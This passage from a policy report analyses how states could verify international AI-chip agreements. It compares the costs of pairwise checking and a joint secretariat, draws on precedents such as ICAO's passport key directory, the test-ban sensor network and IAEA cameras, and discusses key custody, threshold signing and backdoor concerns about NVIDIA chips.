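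A small technical secretariat would be a middle option. States would still check one another in pairs, while the secretariat would keep the list of members, publish the approved firmware, generate the shared random challenges and organise arbitration panels. With 15 staff at $200,000 each, it would cost $3 million a year. If *p* and *u* are both $0.1 million, this arrangement and the $20 million joint body would each cost $22 million at 20 members. Without the secretariat, all-pairs checking stays cheaper than the joint body up to 21 members. Members would therefore have little reason, on cost alone, to do without the secretariat.

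It is debatable whether such a secretariat would confirm the claim that a growing agreement needs no institution. For Koremenos and colleagues, an institution is any explicit arrangement that states negotiate to require, forbid or permit certain conduct, even if it has no staff. The claim is false from the start under that definition, because thirty states with a separate treaty for each pair would have 435 institutions. Vabulas and Snidal (2014), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, draw no sharp boundary and place arrangements between states on a spectrum of formality. In their account, states can replace formal bodies with informal ones when they want speed, flexibility, ambiguity or weaker enforcement.

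The argument from cheap reports is more interesting if it concerns organisations. *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* (Abbott and Snidal, 1998) identifies centralisation and independence as the key properties of formal organisations. This suggests two practical tests, whether a person or office does a task once for all the members and whether it can reach a conclusion that a powerful member dislikes. A published standard for attestation reports passes neither test. A rota for leading inspections centralises some work but creates no independent authority. The secretariat would centralise more. Even if all its decisions needed the members' consent, it would be a joint body as this reference uses the term, because it would be a standing organisation that supports verification.

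Harack and colleagues take no position on whether AI agreements need an international institution, but think one may be unnecessary for some agreements and most valuable for complicated procedures among three or more states. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI models in use, argues more firmly that an attestation is only as useful as the authority that verifies it, and that attestations become a basis for trust between states when a coalition agrees on a shared verification authority and its members recognise one another's attestations. States might be able to arrange mutual recognition by contract, each promising to accept the verdicts of the others' agencies. Allies could probably make that promise, but between rivals it would defeat the purpose of checking. Rivals would need an authority that both accepted, or would have to keep repeating the checks.

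Cost may not decide whether states choose pairwise checking or a joint body. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, considers fit with the problem a weak and incomplete explanation for why states choose informal bodies, and stresses states' preferences and power. A government that expects to lose votes in a joint body may pay for its own verification even when sharing would be cheaper. A small state with no hope of inspecting a superpower on its own may want a joint body even if it is very expensive.

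A secretariat could also become more powerful than its budget suggests. It would have little power if it only published firmware versions that all thirty members had approved. But unanimous approval would be slow, and after a serious security flaw the members might let the secretariat approve an urgent fix by itself. From then on, its staff of 15 would decide which chips in every member state passed their checks.

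## What happened when states automated checks across many borders

No AI agreement exists to test the cost model against, but states already check one another's evidence produced by machines in other fields. Border officers verify the chips in foreign passports, seismologists analyse signed readings from sensors abroad, and nuclear inspectors monitor plants through cameras they leave on site. All three systems have a central body, but only one of those bodies did the checking before part of it was automated.

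### Electronic passports

The chip in an electronic passport holds the owner's details and photograph, signed by the state that issued it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, specifies in *Machine Readable Travel Documents* (2015) that each state has one root key, with which it certifies the keys that sign individual passports. A foreign border post checks the passport's signature, then the certificate of the key that made it, and then a revocation list that shows whether the issuing state has withdrawn that certificate. The check needs no expert training, according to ICAO (2026), and travellers can scan their own documents.

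The border post can do this only if it already holds a root certificate it believes is genuine. Suppose Japan wants to verify Brazilian passports. Brazil sends its root certificate by diplomatic courier or email, or posts it on a website. Japan then confirms through a separate channel, such as a phone call, that the certificate came from Brazil. It may also examine how well Brazil guards the key.

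ICAO recommends that each state replace its root key every three to five years and give other states 90 days' notice. Brazil, for example, can use its old key to sign a certificate for the new one, so Japan doesn't have to confirm the new key by phone. Brazil must also issue a revocation list at least every 90 days, and within 48 hours of revoking a certificate.

More than 160 states now issue electronic passports. If 160 states each sent their revocation lists to all the others separately, one round would take 25,440 deliveries, and four rounds a year would take more than 100,000. DerMarkar similarly calculates in *Public Key Directory*, a 2015 ICAO presentation, that eight states need 56 exchanges to stay up to date and 191 states need 36,290. These totals are twice the number of pairs because both states in a pair have data to send. With a central directory, each state needs only two exchanges,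 one to upload its own data and one to download everyone else's.

ICAO's governing council confirmed the plan for the Public Key Directory in May 2005, according to a draft agreement (ICAO 2005), and the directory opened in 2007. ICAO (2022) explains that pairs of states exchanging keys directly becomes "extremely challenging" as more states issue electronic passports and need current data on time.

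These figures overstate how hard bilateral exchange has to be. If Brazil posts its revocation list on a website, every other state can download it without adding to Brazil's work. Verifying a root certificate takes more effort, but is needed only when two states first deal with each other or when a new key arrives without a link to the old one. The directory therefore saves the most work in collecting files and checking their format, and less in deciding which certificates to trust.

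### What the directory vouches for

A state that joins the directory starts by delivering its root certificate to ICAO. It can send the certificate by diplomatic pouch, or email it and send a printed fingerprint by diplomatic mail for comparison. ICAO then loads the certificate into secure hardware at a formal ceremony. ICAO's *PKD Board Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports 24 such ceremonies during the year, including 13 for which a representative brought the certificate to Montreal in person.

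After that, the process is mostly automated. When the state uploads a certificate or revocation list, the directory checks the signature against the stored root certificate and publishes the file. Anyone can download it for free, including states that have not joined.

For its first thirteen years, the directory used the root certificates only for these internal checks. Since March 2020, ICAO has also published a Master List of them, which contained 536 certificates from 95 issuers at the end of 2025. But ICAO's *Master List Policy and Procedure* (2020) says ICAO doesn't assert that the listed certificates are trusted, only that it has compiled the list with due diligence. Each receiving state has to set its own policy for trusting them. ICAO is less careful on its FAQ page, where it describes the certificates as "trusted by ICAO". A busy border agency could easily take that as permission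 to skip its own checks.

ICAO doesn't certify that passports meet its standards either. Until 2021, the directory kept a separate branch for certificates that broke the rules, but it stopped on the grounds that it was not a regulator. ICAO (2025) reports that some states' electronic passports still don't fully comply with the specifications and warns that this may create a false sense of security. ICAO is now working on a separate scheme to test compliance.

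The directory is centralised but hardly independent by the two tests drawn earlier from Abbott and Snidal. It does a task once for everyone but seldom has to reach a conclusion that a powerful member would dislike. That may help explain why its participants include the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine and Iran.

### The exchanges that stayed bilateral

ICAO's 2015 standard makes bilateral exchange the primary channel for root certificates and revocation lists, with the directory and master lists as secondary channels. The 2020 Master List policy repeats this for root certificates. In practice, most states combine bilateral exchange with downloads from the directory, according to ICAO's *Access to CSCA and DS Certificates*.

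Some passports also hold fingerprints, and a border post needs a special certificate to read them. The agreement behind the directory doesn't cover exchanging these certificates. A state probably wants to decide which foreign governments may read its citizens' fingerprints, but it is willing to let anyone confirm that their passports are genuine.

A state with a capable agency can publish a longer list than the central one. In April 2025, ICAO's Master List had 504 certificates, while the *CSCA Master List* (2025) from BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, had 559 from 112 issuers. Germany signs this list and lets others use it. According to ICAO's *What is a Master List?*, a state that trusts the publisher of such a list can take all its certificates from there instead of arranging a separate exchange with each issuer.

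This shares the work without a joint body. One state does the bilateral exchanges, and the thirtieth or hundredth state to use the results does almost no extra work. Those states have to trust Germany, which is easier for Austria than it would be for a rival. The arrangement partly overlaps with the joint body, because BSI names the directory as one of the channels states use to share these lists.

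### What each new participant costs

The directory had 110 participants in June 2026, including the United Nations, the European Union and Hong Kong, which are not states. ICAO's *PKD Fee Schedule 2026* (2026) sets a registration fee of $15,900 and an annual fee of $18,421.85. Part of the annual fee goes to ICAO and the rest to the private company that runs the computers. Multiplying each part by the number of participants who pay it gives a total of about $1.9 million a year. The small technical secretariat in the cost model would cost $3 million.

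Bundesdruckerei's *Ten years of safe travel worldwide* (2026) announced that the German firm had handed the directory over to its successor, Netrust. Both firms' contracts set a lower fee per participant as more participants join.

| Contract | Participants | Annual operator fee for each | Operator's total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundesdruckerei | 50 | $27,000 | $1.35 million |
| Bundesdruckerei | 75 | $18,000 | $1.35 million |
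| Bundesdruckerei | 100 | $13,350 | $1.34 million |
| Netrust | 100 | $10,800 | $1.08 million |
| Netrust | 125 | $9,300 | $1.16 million |

Under the old contract, doubling the membership from 50 to 100 added nothing to the total bill. Under the new one, 25 more participants add $82,500, or $3,300 each. These are contract prices rather than measured costs, but a company would be unlikely to offer them if each new state created much work.

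ICAO's own part of the fee, by contrast, rose. ICAO's *PKD Fee Schedule 2025* (2025) divided $659,500 among 100 participants, or $6,595 each. For 2026, ICAO needed $771,400, and each share rose to $7,209 even though seven more participants were paying. Automation lowered the cost of computing for each member, but ICAO's staff have taken on more user support and security management with the new system.

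In July 2025, the directory had 104 participants, but more than 50 states that issued electronic passports had not joined. A year earlier, ICAO had written to the states outside the directory to urge them to join or explain why not. Only seven replied, and their reasons included not knowing about the directory, not having settled which authority was responsible, and cost. States outside the directory can still download everyone else's data, though ICAO points out that they usually have to do it by hand. They also lose a convenient way to distribute their own data.

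These states rely on a service that others pay for, so their example doesn't prove that everyone could manage without it. ICAO expects that a purely bilateral system would be complex and prone to errors. If the directory closed, large states could probably maintain their own lists, as Germany does, and small ones would copy the list of a state they trusted.

ICAO is much older than the electronic passport, but states created its directory more recently, to handle a new task that came with automation. They had long sent one another specimen passports so that officers would know what to look for, and a specimen stays useful for years. Certificates expire and sometimes need revoking, so governments had to keep sending one another new files, even though the checks took almost no effort at the border. An AI agreement built on signed reports would likewise require states to keep exchanging reference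 values and revocation data.

### Sensors for the nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. To detect violations, its signatories planned a network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The stations record tremors in the ground, sound waves in the sea and the air, and radioactive particles and gases. They sign their data digitally because most of them are on the territory of states that might one day want to hide something. The mathematician Gustavus Simmons had worked on authenticating sensor data for earlier test-ban proposals.

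The data goes to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Software there combines the readings into a list of possible events, and human analysts correct the list, since automatic processing produces false events and misses some real ones. Every signatory can get the bulletins and the raw data, so even a state with no seismologists abroad gets readings from all over the world. If each of the treaty's 187 signatories wanted one sensor of its own in every other host country, they would need more than 16,000 sensors.

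The signatures alone would not have removed the need for the data centre. A single station can detect that the ground shook, but locating an explosion requires combining readings from several stations, and doing this once for everyone avoids a great deal of repeated work. A signed report from an AI chip can be useful by itself, so the case for a central data centre is weaker for chips.

The treaty's protocol leaves the final judgement about any event to the states. The data centre can report that something with the characteristics of an explosion happened at a certain place and time, but governments decide whether it was a bomb test, often with the help of their own national data centres. Once the treaty is in force, an on-site inspection will need the approval of at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council. The treaty is not yet in force because several states whose ratification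 it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

No permanent test-ban organisation existed before the network. An international group of scientists ran trials of data exchange from the 1980s, and the signatories set up a preparatory commission in November 1996 to build the stations and the data centre. The commission has recently cost roughly $130 million a year, or about $700,000 per signatory on average, with rich states paying far more than poor ones. A few powers could do without the shared network. The United States has its own worldwide detection network, and the treaty allows states to use evidence from such national systems. Without the shared network, most other members would have to rely on what those powers chose to tell them.

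### Cameras in nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states don't divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. It inspected plants in person for decades before it could receive data from them electronically. Today it has well over a thousand cameras in nuclear facilities, along with tamper-evident seals on containers and radiation detectors that record when fuel moves. Many of these devices work unattended, and some send encrypted data to the agency's offices.

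This equipment mainly saves inspectors from waiting and travelling. Under the agency's traditional rules for spent fuel, inspectors visited a typical power reactor about every three months, so that a diversion could not go unnoticed for much longer. If they can use cameras and seals to confirm remotely that nobody has touched the fuel, they can skip some of the visits between the yearly counts.

The total number of inspector-days the equipment has saved is hard to estimate, because the agency introduced remote monitoring around the same time as it relaxed the inspection schedule for states where it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear material. A fall in visits to those states might be due as much to the new schedule as to the cameras. Some work also shifted to reviewing the images and maintaining the devices.

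Inspectors still visit sites to count and weigh nuclear material, take samples, replace seals, compare buildings with their declared designs, and look for undeclared activities. They have spent roughly 14,000 days a year in the field in recent years. The agency's regular budget for safeguards is about €150 million a year, many times what passport certificates cost, mainly because people still have to inspect sites in person.

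Here the central body came first, so we can't tell from this case whether states with cheap cameras would have founded one. It does suggest that automation need not make an existing inspectorate redundant. Argentina and Brazil offer a more direct test. In 1991 they created a joint agency to send Brazilian inspectors to Argentine nuclear plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. According to the cost model, two states would waste money by founding a joint body, but these two presumably wanted a lasting sign of good faith after years of rivalry. The IAEA also continued to inspect them.

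### Evidence that its owner wants others to believe

Passports are the closest technical parallel to chip attestation, but the incentives are very different. A state wants foreign border posts to accept its passports. ICAO tells prospective participants that their citizens may cross borders faster and that wider trust in their passports can count in decisions on visa-free travel. Issuing states therefore have good reason to upload correct certificates and fix faults. A state hiding a forbidden training run would prefer its chips to send no reports, or reports that omitted the run.

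A government can also issue a spy a passport in a false name, and its digital signature will pass every check. A few such cases are tolerable in border control, but the checks in an AI agreement are mainly meant to catch deliberate deception by governments.

A failed check is also easier to deal with at an airport than at a rival's data centre. Under ICAO's standard, a failed electronic check doesn't by itself make a passport invalid. An officer can examine the booklet and question the traveller, which usually settles the matter. A failed report from a rival's data centre could put the agreement at risk.

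Because of these differences, a joint body for AI would probably have to do more than the passport directory does. Even states that wanted others to believe their documents paid for a shared office, and that office could stay small because it left questions of trust to its members. Rivals that suspect one another would need more help with disputed evidence, though they might find it harder to agree on who should provide it.

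The test-ban network does have to deal with states that would hide a violation, but detection is easier because an underground explosion shakes the ground in neighbouring countries, where the tester can't switch off the sensors. A training run sends out no comparable signal.

Nuclear inspections are closer to what an AI agreement would involve, because the inspectors' devices sit inside buildings that the inspected state controls. In June 2022, Iran removed 27 IAEA cameras. The agency could tell all its members at once that the cameras were gone, but it could not recover what they would have recorded. Under a pairwise arrangement, an inspecting state that lost its cameras would also have had to persuade every other government that its account was true.

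## Who would hold the keys

Inspectors knew when Iran removed the cameras, but a state that controlled the right cryptographic key could keep sending false reports that passed every check without their knowing. It could also make honest reports from another state's chips fail. NVIDIA's customers rarely have to ask who holds these keys, but members of an agreement would have to agree on who should hold them before relying on the reports.

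### What the keys can do

The keys give their holders several separate powers. The holder of the root key certifies device keys, so it could also certify keys that aren't inside any chip. An ordinary computer with those keys could then sign reports as if it were many GPUs. A cheating state might move 10,000 chips to a secret site and leave such a computer in the old building to send reports in their place. The reports would arrive on time, and only an inspector who came to count the chips would notice.

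The power to sign firmware is harder to abuse on its own. Its holder could approve a version that hides what the chip is doing, but that version's fingerprint wouldn't match the reference values. This would work only if the holder also publishes the reference values or persuades the publisher to list the bad version.

Some designs also make it possible to switch chips off. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, describes chips that need a current licence signed by the government of the place where they operate. These licences would have a legitimate use if, for example, a state reported 5,000 chips lost in transit. The state might be hiding the chips, but its partners would worry less if they could confirm that nobody had renewed the licences.

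| Power | How a dishonest holder could help a cheat | How it could harm an honest state |
|---|---|---|
| Vouching for device keys | Certify keys that are not in any chip | Refuse certificates for new chips |
| Signing firmware | Sign firmware that conceals a chip's work | Withhold security fixes |
| Publishing reference values | List the fingerprint of bad firmware | Leave out good firmware, so that honest reports fail |
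| Revoking certificates | Leave a stolen key valid | Revoke the certificates of honest chips |
| Running landmark servers | Understate how long a reply took | Overstate the time, or stop sending challenges |
| Licensing chips to run | Renew licences for "lost" chips | Let licences lapse, which stops the chips |

A verifier can exercise several of these powers itself. It can keep its own lists of approved firmware and revoked chips, and decide which landmarks to trust. It can also limit the damage from a misused root key. If inspectors recorded each chip's public key at the factory, a verifier could reject any key missing from that register, including any falsely certified later. But no verifier can make a chip accept firmware or a licence that the authorised holder hasn't signed.

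### One company, one state or one office

Leaving the keys with the chipmaker costs least, because NVIDIA already has the equipment and the staff. The company would also risk its reputation if customers learned that it had certified false keys. But it has to obey American law. If the United States and China used NVIDIA's GPUs and checked each other's data centres, Washington might secretly order the company to vouch for chips that didn't exist, which Beijing couldn't do. The same kind of report would therefore be stronger evidence about China than about the United States. If the chip-supplier state held the root key itself, it could vouch for nonexistent chips without the company's cooperation.

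Few partners would let a host state vouch for its own chips, but they might let it license them, since they lose nothing if it switches off its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie warn, however, that a government could abuse this power over the people who use those data centres. They suggest that chips could accept a licence from any one of several major states, so that a chip would stop only if all of them refused. But a state on that list could then renew the licences of chips it was hiding.

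A joint body could manage the keys, since it has no data centres of its own to hide. The secretariat of the nuclear test-ban monitoring network has much of this role, as *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) explains. The paper comes from Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory that has long worked on treaty monitoring. Each station generates its keys inside a security token and sends the public key to a certificate authority through the secretariat's portal. The secretariat also authorises key management and commands such as calibration. National data centres can fetch the certificates and check the signatures themselves to confirm that a reading is authentic, but they have to trust the secretariat about which keys belong to the stations.

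Analysts compare each seismic station's signals with those from the rest of the network, so a false key would not be enough to fake a convincing earthquake. AI chips' reports can't be cross-checked in this way, so a dishonest key-holder could do more harm. Even for the test ban, *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996) flagged the international data centre as a potential single point of failure. An office that held the root key for thirty states would raise the same concern, since one thief or corrupt official might be able to compromise it.

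### Evidence that neither side can forge alone

Two states can avoid choosing a single holder if each contributes a key. Gustavus Simmons, who worked on this problem at Sandia for years, recalls in *The history of subliminal channels* (1998) a plan that the United States considered in 1978. It would have let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Moscow would have accepted the plan only if the messages carried signatures that it could check and Washington couldn't forge.

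A test ban posed a similar problem. A monitoring state would place a sensor on the host's territory, and the host might alter the readings. The host, in turn, feared that the sensor might transmit military secrets along with the seismic data, and wanted to read every message. If both sides use one secret key, anyone who can read an encrypted message can also forge one. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains that the host therefore can't have the key until the message has gone, and has to trust the monitor until then. With a pair of keys, one to encrypt and one to decrypt, the host can have the decryption key from the start and read each message before forwarding it, but still can't forge one. The host can't rule out leaks even then, because Simmons found that a sender can hide information in the signature itself.

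Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014) let the host review signed data in much the same way in a system for monitoring nuclear warheads.

A monitor that held the only signing key could also lie. It could forge readings of a nuclear test and accuse the host, and other governments could not tell who was lying. Simmons's 1988 paper, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, proposes chaining two or more authentication channels. In outline, each party contributes a channel with its own secret key, and every reading passes through all of them. Each party needs to trust only its own channel. A forgery would escape detection only if all the parties colluded, and an outside arbiter can verify that the data are genuine.

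One party also cannot spoil the evidence for the others. If the host published its own key and then claimed that anyone could have faked an awkward reading, the others could still rely on their own channels. After nearly two decades of development, Simmons considered this a complete technical solution. But he assumed that the sensor had not been rigged and that cheats could only tamper with its data, whereas the maker of an AI chip may control what the chip measures.

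The approach suits states that distrust each other's equipment. A 1970s American design for sensors in missile silos encrypted each message with a Russian device and then with an American one. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) combines American and Russian fingerprinting algorithms, partly for technical strength and partly for political reasons. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya describes joint work on a network tap for AI agreements that both sides could trust, even though each trusts only its own processors. Optical splitters would let each side's processors monitor the other's.

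A simple equivalent for chips would require two certificates for every device key, one from each side. Both sides would have to examine a chip before it could report, and neither could certify a nonexistent chip alone. This would work well enough for two states, but if thirty states each had to issue a certificate, a single lost key or government that refused to sign could keep every new chip out of the agreement.

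### Any two of three

Threshold signing lets some of the key holders sign without the rest. It grew out of secret sharing, which George Blakley and Adi Shamir invented independently in 1979. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, links the development of secret sharing to American fears that a Soviet strike could kill the president and leave the nuclear arsenal intact but useless. The government wanted combinations of surviving officials to be able to unlock the weapons.

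In the basic version, the secret is the height at which a line on a graph crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one point on the line. Any two holders can combine their points to find the line and the secret, but one holder alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. Holders can have different weights. In Anderson's example, two cabinet ministers, three generals, or one minister and two generals can arm a weapon.

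Rebuilding a key is risky because the person whose computer combines the shares then has the whole key. In threshold signing, each holder uses its share to compute part of a signature. Any *t* of the *n* holders can combine their parts into one ordinary signature, and nobody ever has the complete key. A verifier checks that signature against one public key, however many states hold shares.

Suppose the United States, China and India share a root key under a 2-of-3 rule. No state can certify a false chip alone, but any two can. If one state refuses to sign, or loses its share in a fire, the other two can still certify new chips, so blocking a certificate also takes two states.

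| Rule | Holders needed to forge | Holders needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 20 of 30 | 20 | 11 |
| 30 of 30 | 30 | 1 |

It takes *t* holders to forge and *n* − *t* + 1 to block, and these always add up to *n* + 1, so a rule that makes forgery harder makes obstruction easier. The members could choose a different threshold for each power, depending on which abuse they fear more. They would probably want a high one for certifying device keys. If they mainly feared that someone would switch off their data centres, they would want a low one for licences, as in the proposal to accept a licence from any one major state. If they wanted AI development to proceed only by common consent, they would choose a higher one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* raises this possibility, with chips that need several states' approval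 for a large new training run.

A high threshold can prevent a disaster if the holders think for themselves. During the Cuban missile crisis, three senior officers on a Soviet submarine had to agree before it could fire a nuclear torpedo, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. But Anderson also tells of six American nuclear warheads that went missing for 36 hours in 2007. They were flown from North Dakota to Louisiana because people at every stage skipped their checks or did them badly. If five people check independently and each has a one in ten chance of missing an error, all five should miss it only once in 100,000 times. But thirty governments that had to approve a routine certificate might each assume that another had looked at it.

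### Who approves an update

Aarne and Petrie consider a more demanding use of shared keys, in which guarantee processors both report on compliance and enforce rules. An update can then change the rules for every chip. In their basic version, a small group of approvers, each a major state or a bloc, has its public keys built into the processors. A processor accepts an update only if every approver has signed it. Each update expires, perhaps after three months, and a chip that hasn't received a new one by then locks down. If the approvers can't agree on a replacement, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the current version.

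Requiring unanimous approval stops some states from turning the rules against others. It also lets the approver least worried about a risk block action on it, and adding approvers makes this more likely. Smaller states could share one approver's seat, which would give them a say without adding many vetoes.

A supermajority would be quicker but could single out a major power. It might slow down the type of chip that power mainly used, to make it share its technology. Major powers would therefore want enough votes to block updates. When an update needs *k* of *n* votes, blocking it takes *n* − *k* + 1 votes, one more than Aarne and Petrie state. For example, if an update needs seven of ten votes, a state with three votes can't block it because the other seven are enough to pass it, so the state needs four.

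Expiry keeps everyone on the current rules. If states only promised to update, one of them could wait until the others had installed a stricter rule and then be the only state still able to break it. But expiry also means that an approver that had secretly freed its own chips from the mechanism could refuse to sign any new update and wait for its rivals' chips to lock down.

Extensions remove that threat but create another. An approver that could grant them alone might sign a strict new rule with the others and then secretly extend the old version for a few of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer version existed. Requiring a majority prevents this, but with three approvers it would let two of them coerce the third. Attestation would show which version a chip was running, except for chips that a state claimed to have lost. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping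 each approver's key in a processor that numbers every signature and will not sign conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

Instead of locking down, a chip could fall back on a baseline ruleset that no later update could remove. The baseline would always allow small-scale computation, and Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. A hospital could go on running a small diagnostic model while governments disagreed about new rules. States might also accept majority voting more readily if they could reject a new rule and keep the baseline. But living under the baseline would mean staying out of frontier research, which a major power probably wouldn't agree to do indefinitely, and the baseline would be very hard to build into early versions. Another option is a ratchet, which would only let rules loosen. Chip owners could then ignore any update that restricted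 them, including one that fixed a security flaw.

It isn't obvious that states should give one another this much control. Aarne and Petrie model two rivals and set the value of keeping the agreement at 1. Breaking it first pays if

value of winning the race × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance of winning > 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, a state gains by cheating only if it has at least a 74% chance of winning. When chips only report violations, the other side can respond as soon as it detects one. The cheating state's chance of winning might then be 60%, which makes cheating worth 0.81. When chips enforce rules, the other side has to free its own chips from those rules before it can respond. If that delay raised the cheating state's chance to 80%, cheating would be worth 1.08.

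The 60% and 80% figures are illustrative, and the model treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe, which makes cheating look less tempting than it might be. A reporting agreement could also collapse more suddenly, because nothing in the chips would restrain members. Aarne and Petrie still think it would probably be the more stable of the two. If they are right, members don't need the kind of key-sharing that would be hardest to manage.

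### Checking members and controlling members

A state needs only the public keys to check reports, which is one reason to prefer signatures to shared secret keys in a large agreement. If a chip shared one secret with all 29 foreign verifiers, any of them could forge its reports. If it shared a different secret with each, a million chips would need 29 million secrets. Draelos's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key authentication for multilateral monitoring.

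Adding a state that shares control can make firmware updates harder to approve. If each of *n* holders independently approves an update with a probability of 0.95, the chance that all of them approve is 0.95^*n*, or 90% with two holders, 60% with ten and 21% with thirty. Of the 24 firmware releases a year imagined earlier, about 22 would pass at the first attempt with two holders, but only about five with thirty. Holders would often refuse in blocs, so the real chance of unanimity might be higher. The delay would still be serious when the update fixed a flaw that attackers were already using.

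Lowering the threshold to 27 approvals out of 30 would raise an update's chance of passing from 21% to 94%, although up to three states would have to accept decisions they had opposed. Alternatively, five states could hold the keys under a 4-of-5 rule, and 98% of updates would pass. The other 25 states could still check every report without slowing anything down.

Those 25 would have some power, but less than the holders. A checking member can study new firmware and refuse to believe reports from chips that run it. But it can't stop those chips from running the firmware, and it can't reverse a decision by the holders to revoke its own chips. Brazil might accept this in an agreement that only required reports, since a bad decision would damage trust but leave its data centres working. It would have more reason to demand a share of the keys if the holders could switch its chips off.

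Each new holder also needs secure equipment, vetted staff and somebody who can respond to an emergency at night. Under threshold signing, existing holders can issue new shares without changing the public key, so the chips don't need to be altered. In the basic version with built-in approvers, a new approver's public key would presumably have to reach every chip already in use. When a holder leaves, the others can replace their shares and destroy the old ones. The departed holder's share is then harmless unless enough of the others kept their old shares to reach the signing threshold with it.

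### Whether shared keys already make a joint body

Two states can manage a pair of keys without creating an organisation. Each signs the certificates it approves, and a certificate is valid when it has both signatures. Three ministries could run a 2-of-3 key with a written procedure and a few meetings a year, so they wouldn't need a standing organisation with its own headquarters and permanent staff.

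A shared key would nevertheless pass both tests drawn from Abbott and Snidal. Its three holders make one decision for all the members, and any two can overrule the third. If the United States is one of the holders, the other two can certify a Chinese chip over its objections. A shared key can therefore centralise more authority than the passport directory does, even if it has no staff.

Somebody has to test each update before the holders sign it, call the holders together after a security breach, replace lost shares and record who holds the current ones. Aarne and Petrie expect that guarantee processors would eventually need an international body or forum. It would set a trusted design, oversee production, keep a register of chips and data centres, and decide which chips the rules should cover. Two states might divide these jobs, but thirty would find it hard to do them without a permanent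 office.

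## Whether rivals would trust chips from a supplier state

Several states can share a root key so that none of them can certify false chips alone, but this doesn't protect against a chip designed to send false reports. In his scheme for test-ban sensors, Simmons assumed that nobody had rigged the sensor, but a government judging reports from a rival's chips can't assume that. American companies design most of the advanced AI chips now in use, so the main question is whether China and other states wary of Washington would trust those chips' reports. American officials would have similar questions about Huawei's chips if the same agreement covered them.

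### Forged reports, hidden switches and altered chips

A verifier may fear that the supplier state can forge reports in its own favour. An American chip might contain a secret command that makes it report approved firmware while it runs something else. Data centres in Texas could use the command, and Chinese verifiers would see only valid reports. A Chinese data centre with the same chips could not use the command, because nobody there would know it.

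A host state may also fear that the channel that carries reports out of its data centres could carry secrets too, or that the supplier could use it to switch the chips off. The host can reduce the risk of leaks by reading each message before it leaves, although Simmons showed that a signature can hide information. The host has no similar defence against a chip that stops working unless a foreign office keeps renewing the chip's licence.

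Even if the supplier is honest, other members have to worry that the host will tamper with the chips. People with physical access to commercial secure hardware have defeated its protections more than once. A strong tamper-proof enclosure would help, but it would also stop the host from opening its own chips to look for a backdoor (a hidden way around normal security checks), which could make a dishonest supplier harder to catch.

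If the United States and China both used NVIDIA's chips, China would fear that reports from chips in Texas were forged and that its own chips in Inner Mongolia could be shut down remotely. The United States would mainly fear that Chinese engineers had altered the chips they held.

### China's questions to NVIDIA

Fear of spying and remote shutdown has already caused a public dispute. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and to provide documents. In a statement quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips, and claimed that American AI experts had revealed mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown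 in NVIDIA's products. The regulator cited three Chinese laws on security and data.

The statement relied on what Americans had said and described no test of a chip. But the American proposals were real. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the Chip Security Act as introduced. The bill would have required location checks within 180 days and a study of further mechanisms, such as throttling a chip's functions, which the government could have made mandatory within two years. It also had safeguards against disabling chips without due process. A Chinese official who read the bill could reasonably conclude that future chips might do things that present ones couldn't.

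NVIDIA denied the accusation, and on 5 August it published a longer denial in English and Chinese, according to BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia urges US against location verification, reiterates its chips have no backdoors* (2025). In that post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA argues that built-in remote controls would give hackers a single point to attack. Its main example is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip promoted by the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 1993, whose keys the government could obtain. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and customers lost confidence in products that might contain it. NVIDIA does not object to optional monitoring software that customers control.

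NVIDIA's post denying that its chips have backdoors couldn't settle whether they do, because a company that had built one, perhaps under a secret government order, would publish the same denial. The post also describes the chips only as they are now. NVIDIA's GPUs run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and a later update could add a function the original chip lacked.

American policy since then has given Beijing reasons for both calm and suspicion. The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed by 42 votes to none required neither location tracking nor remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). 聯合新聞網's *防走私！輝達加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* reports that Fleet Intelligence, which NVIDIA now requires of foreign neoclouds for American audits, contains no remote switch. But Representative Bill Foster plans to propose a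 stricter law in 2027, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Every advanced chip would need a licence and would have to verify it before going online. If Congress passed that law, whoever issued the licences could stop a chip by refusing to renew its licence, which would give China firmer grounds for suspicion than rumours about remote shutdown.

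### Buying a chip and believing it

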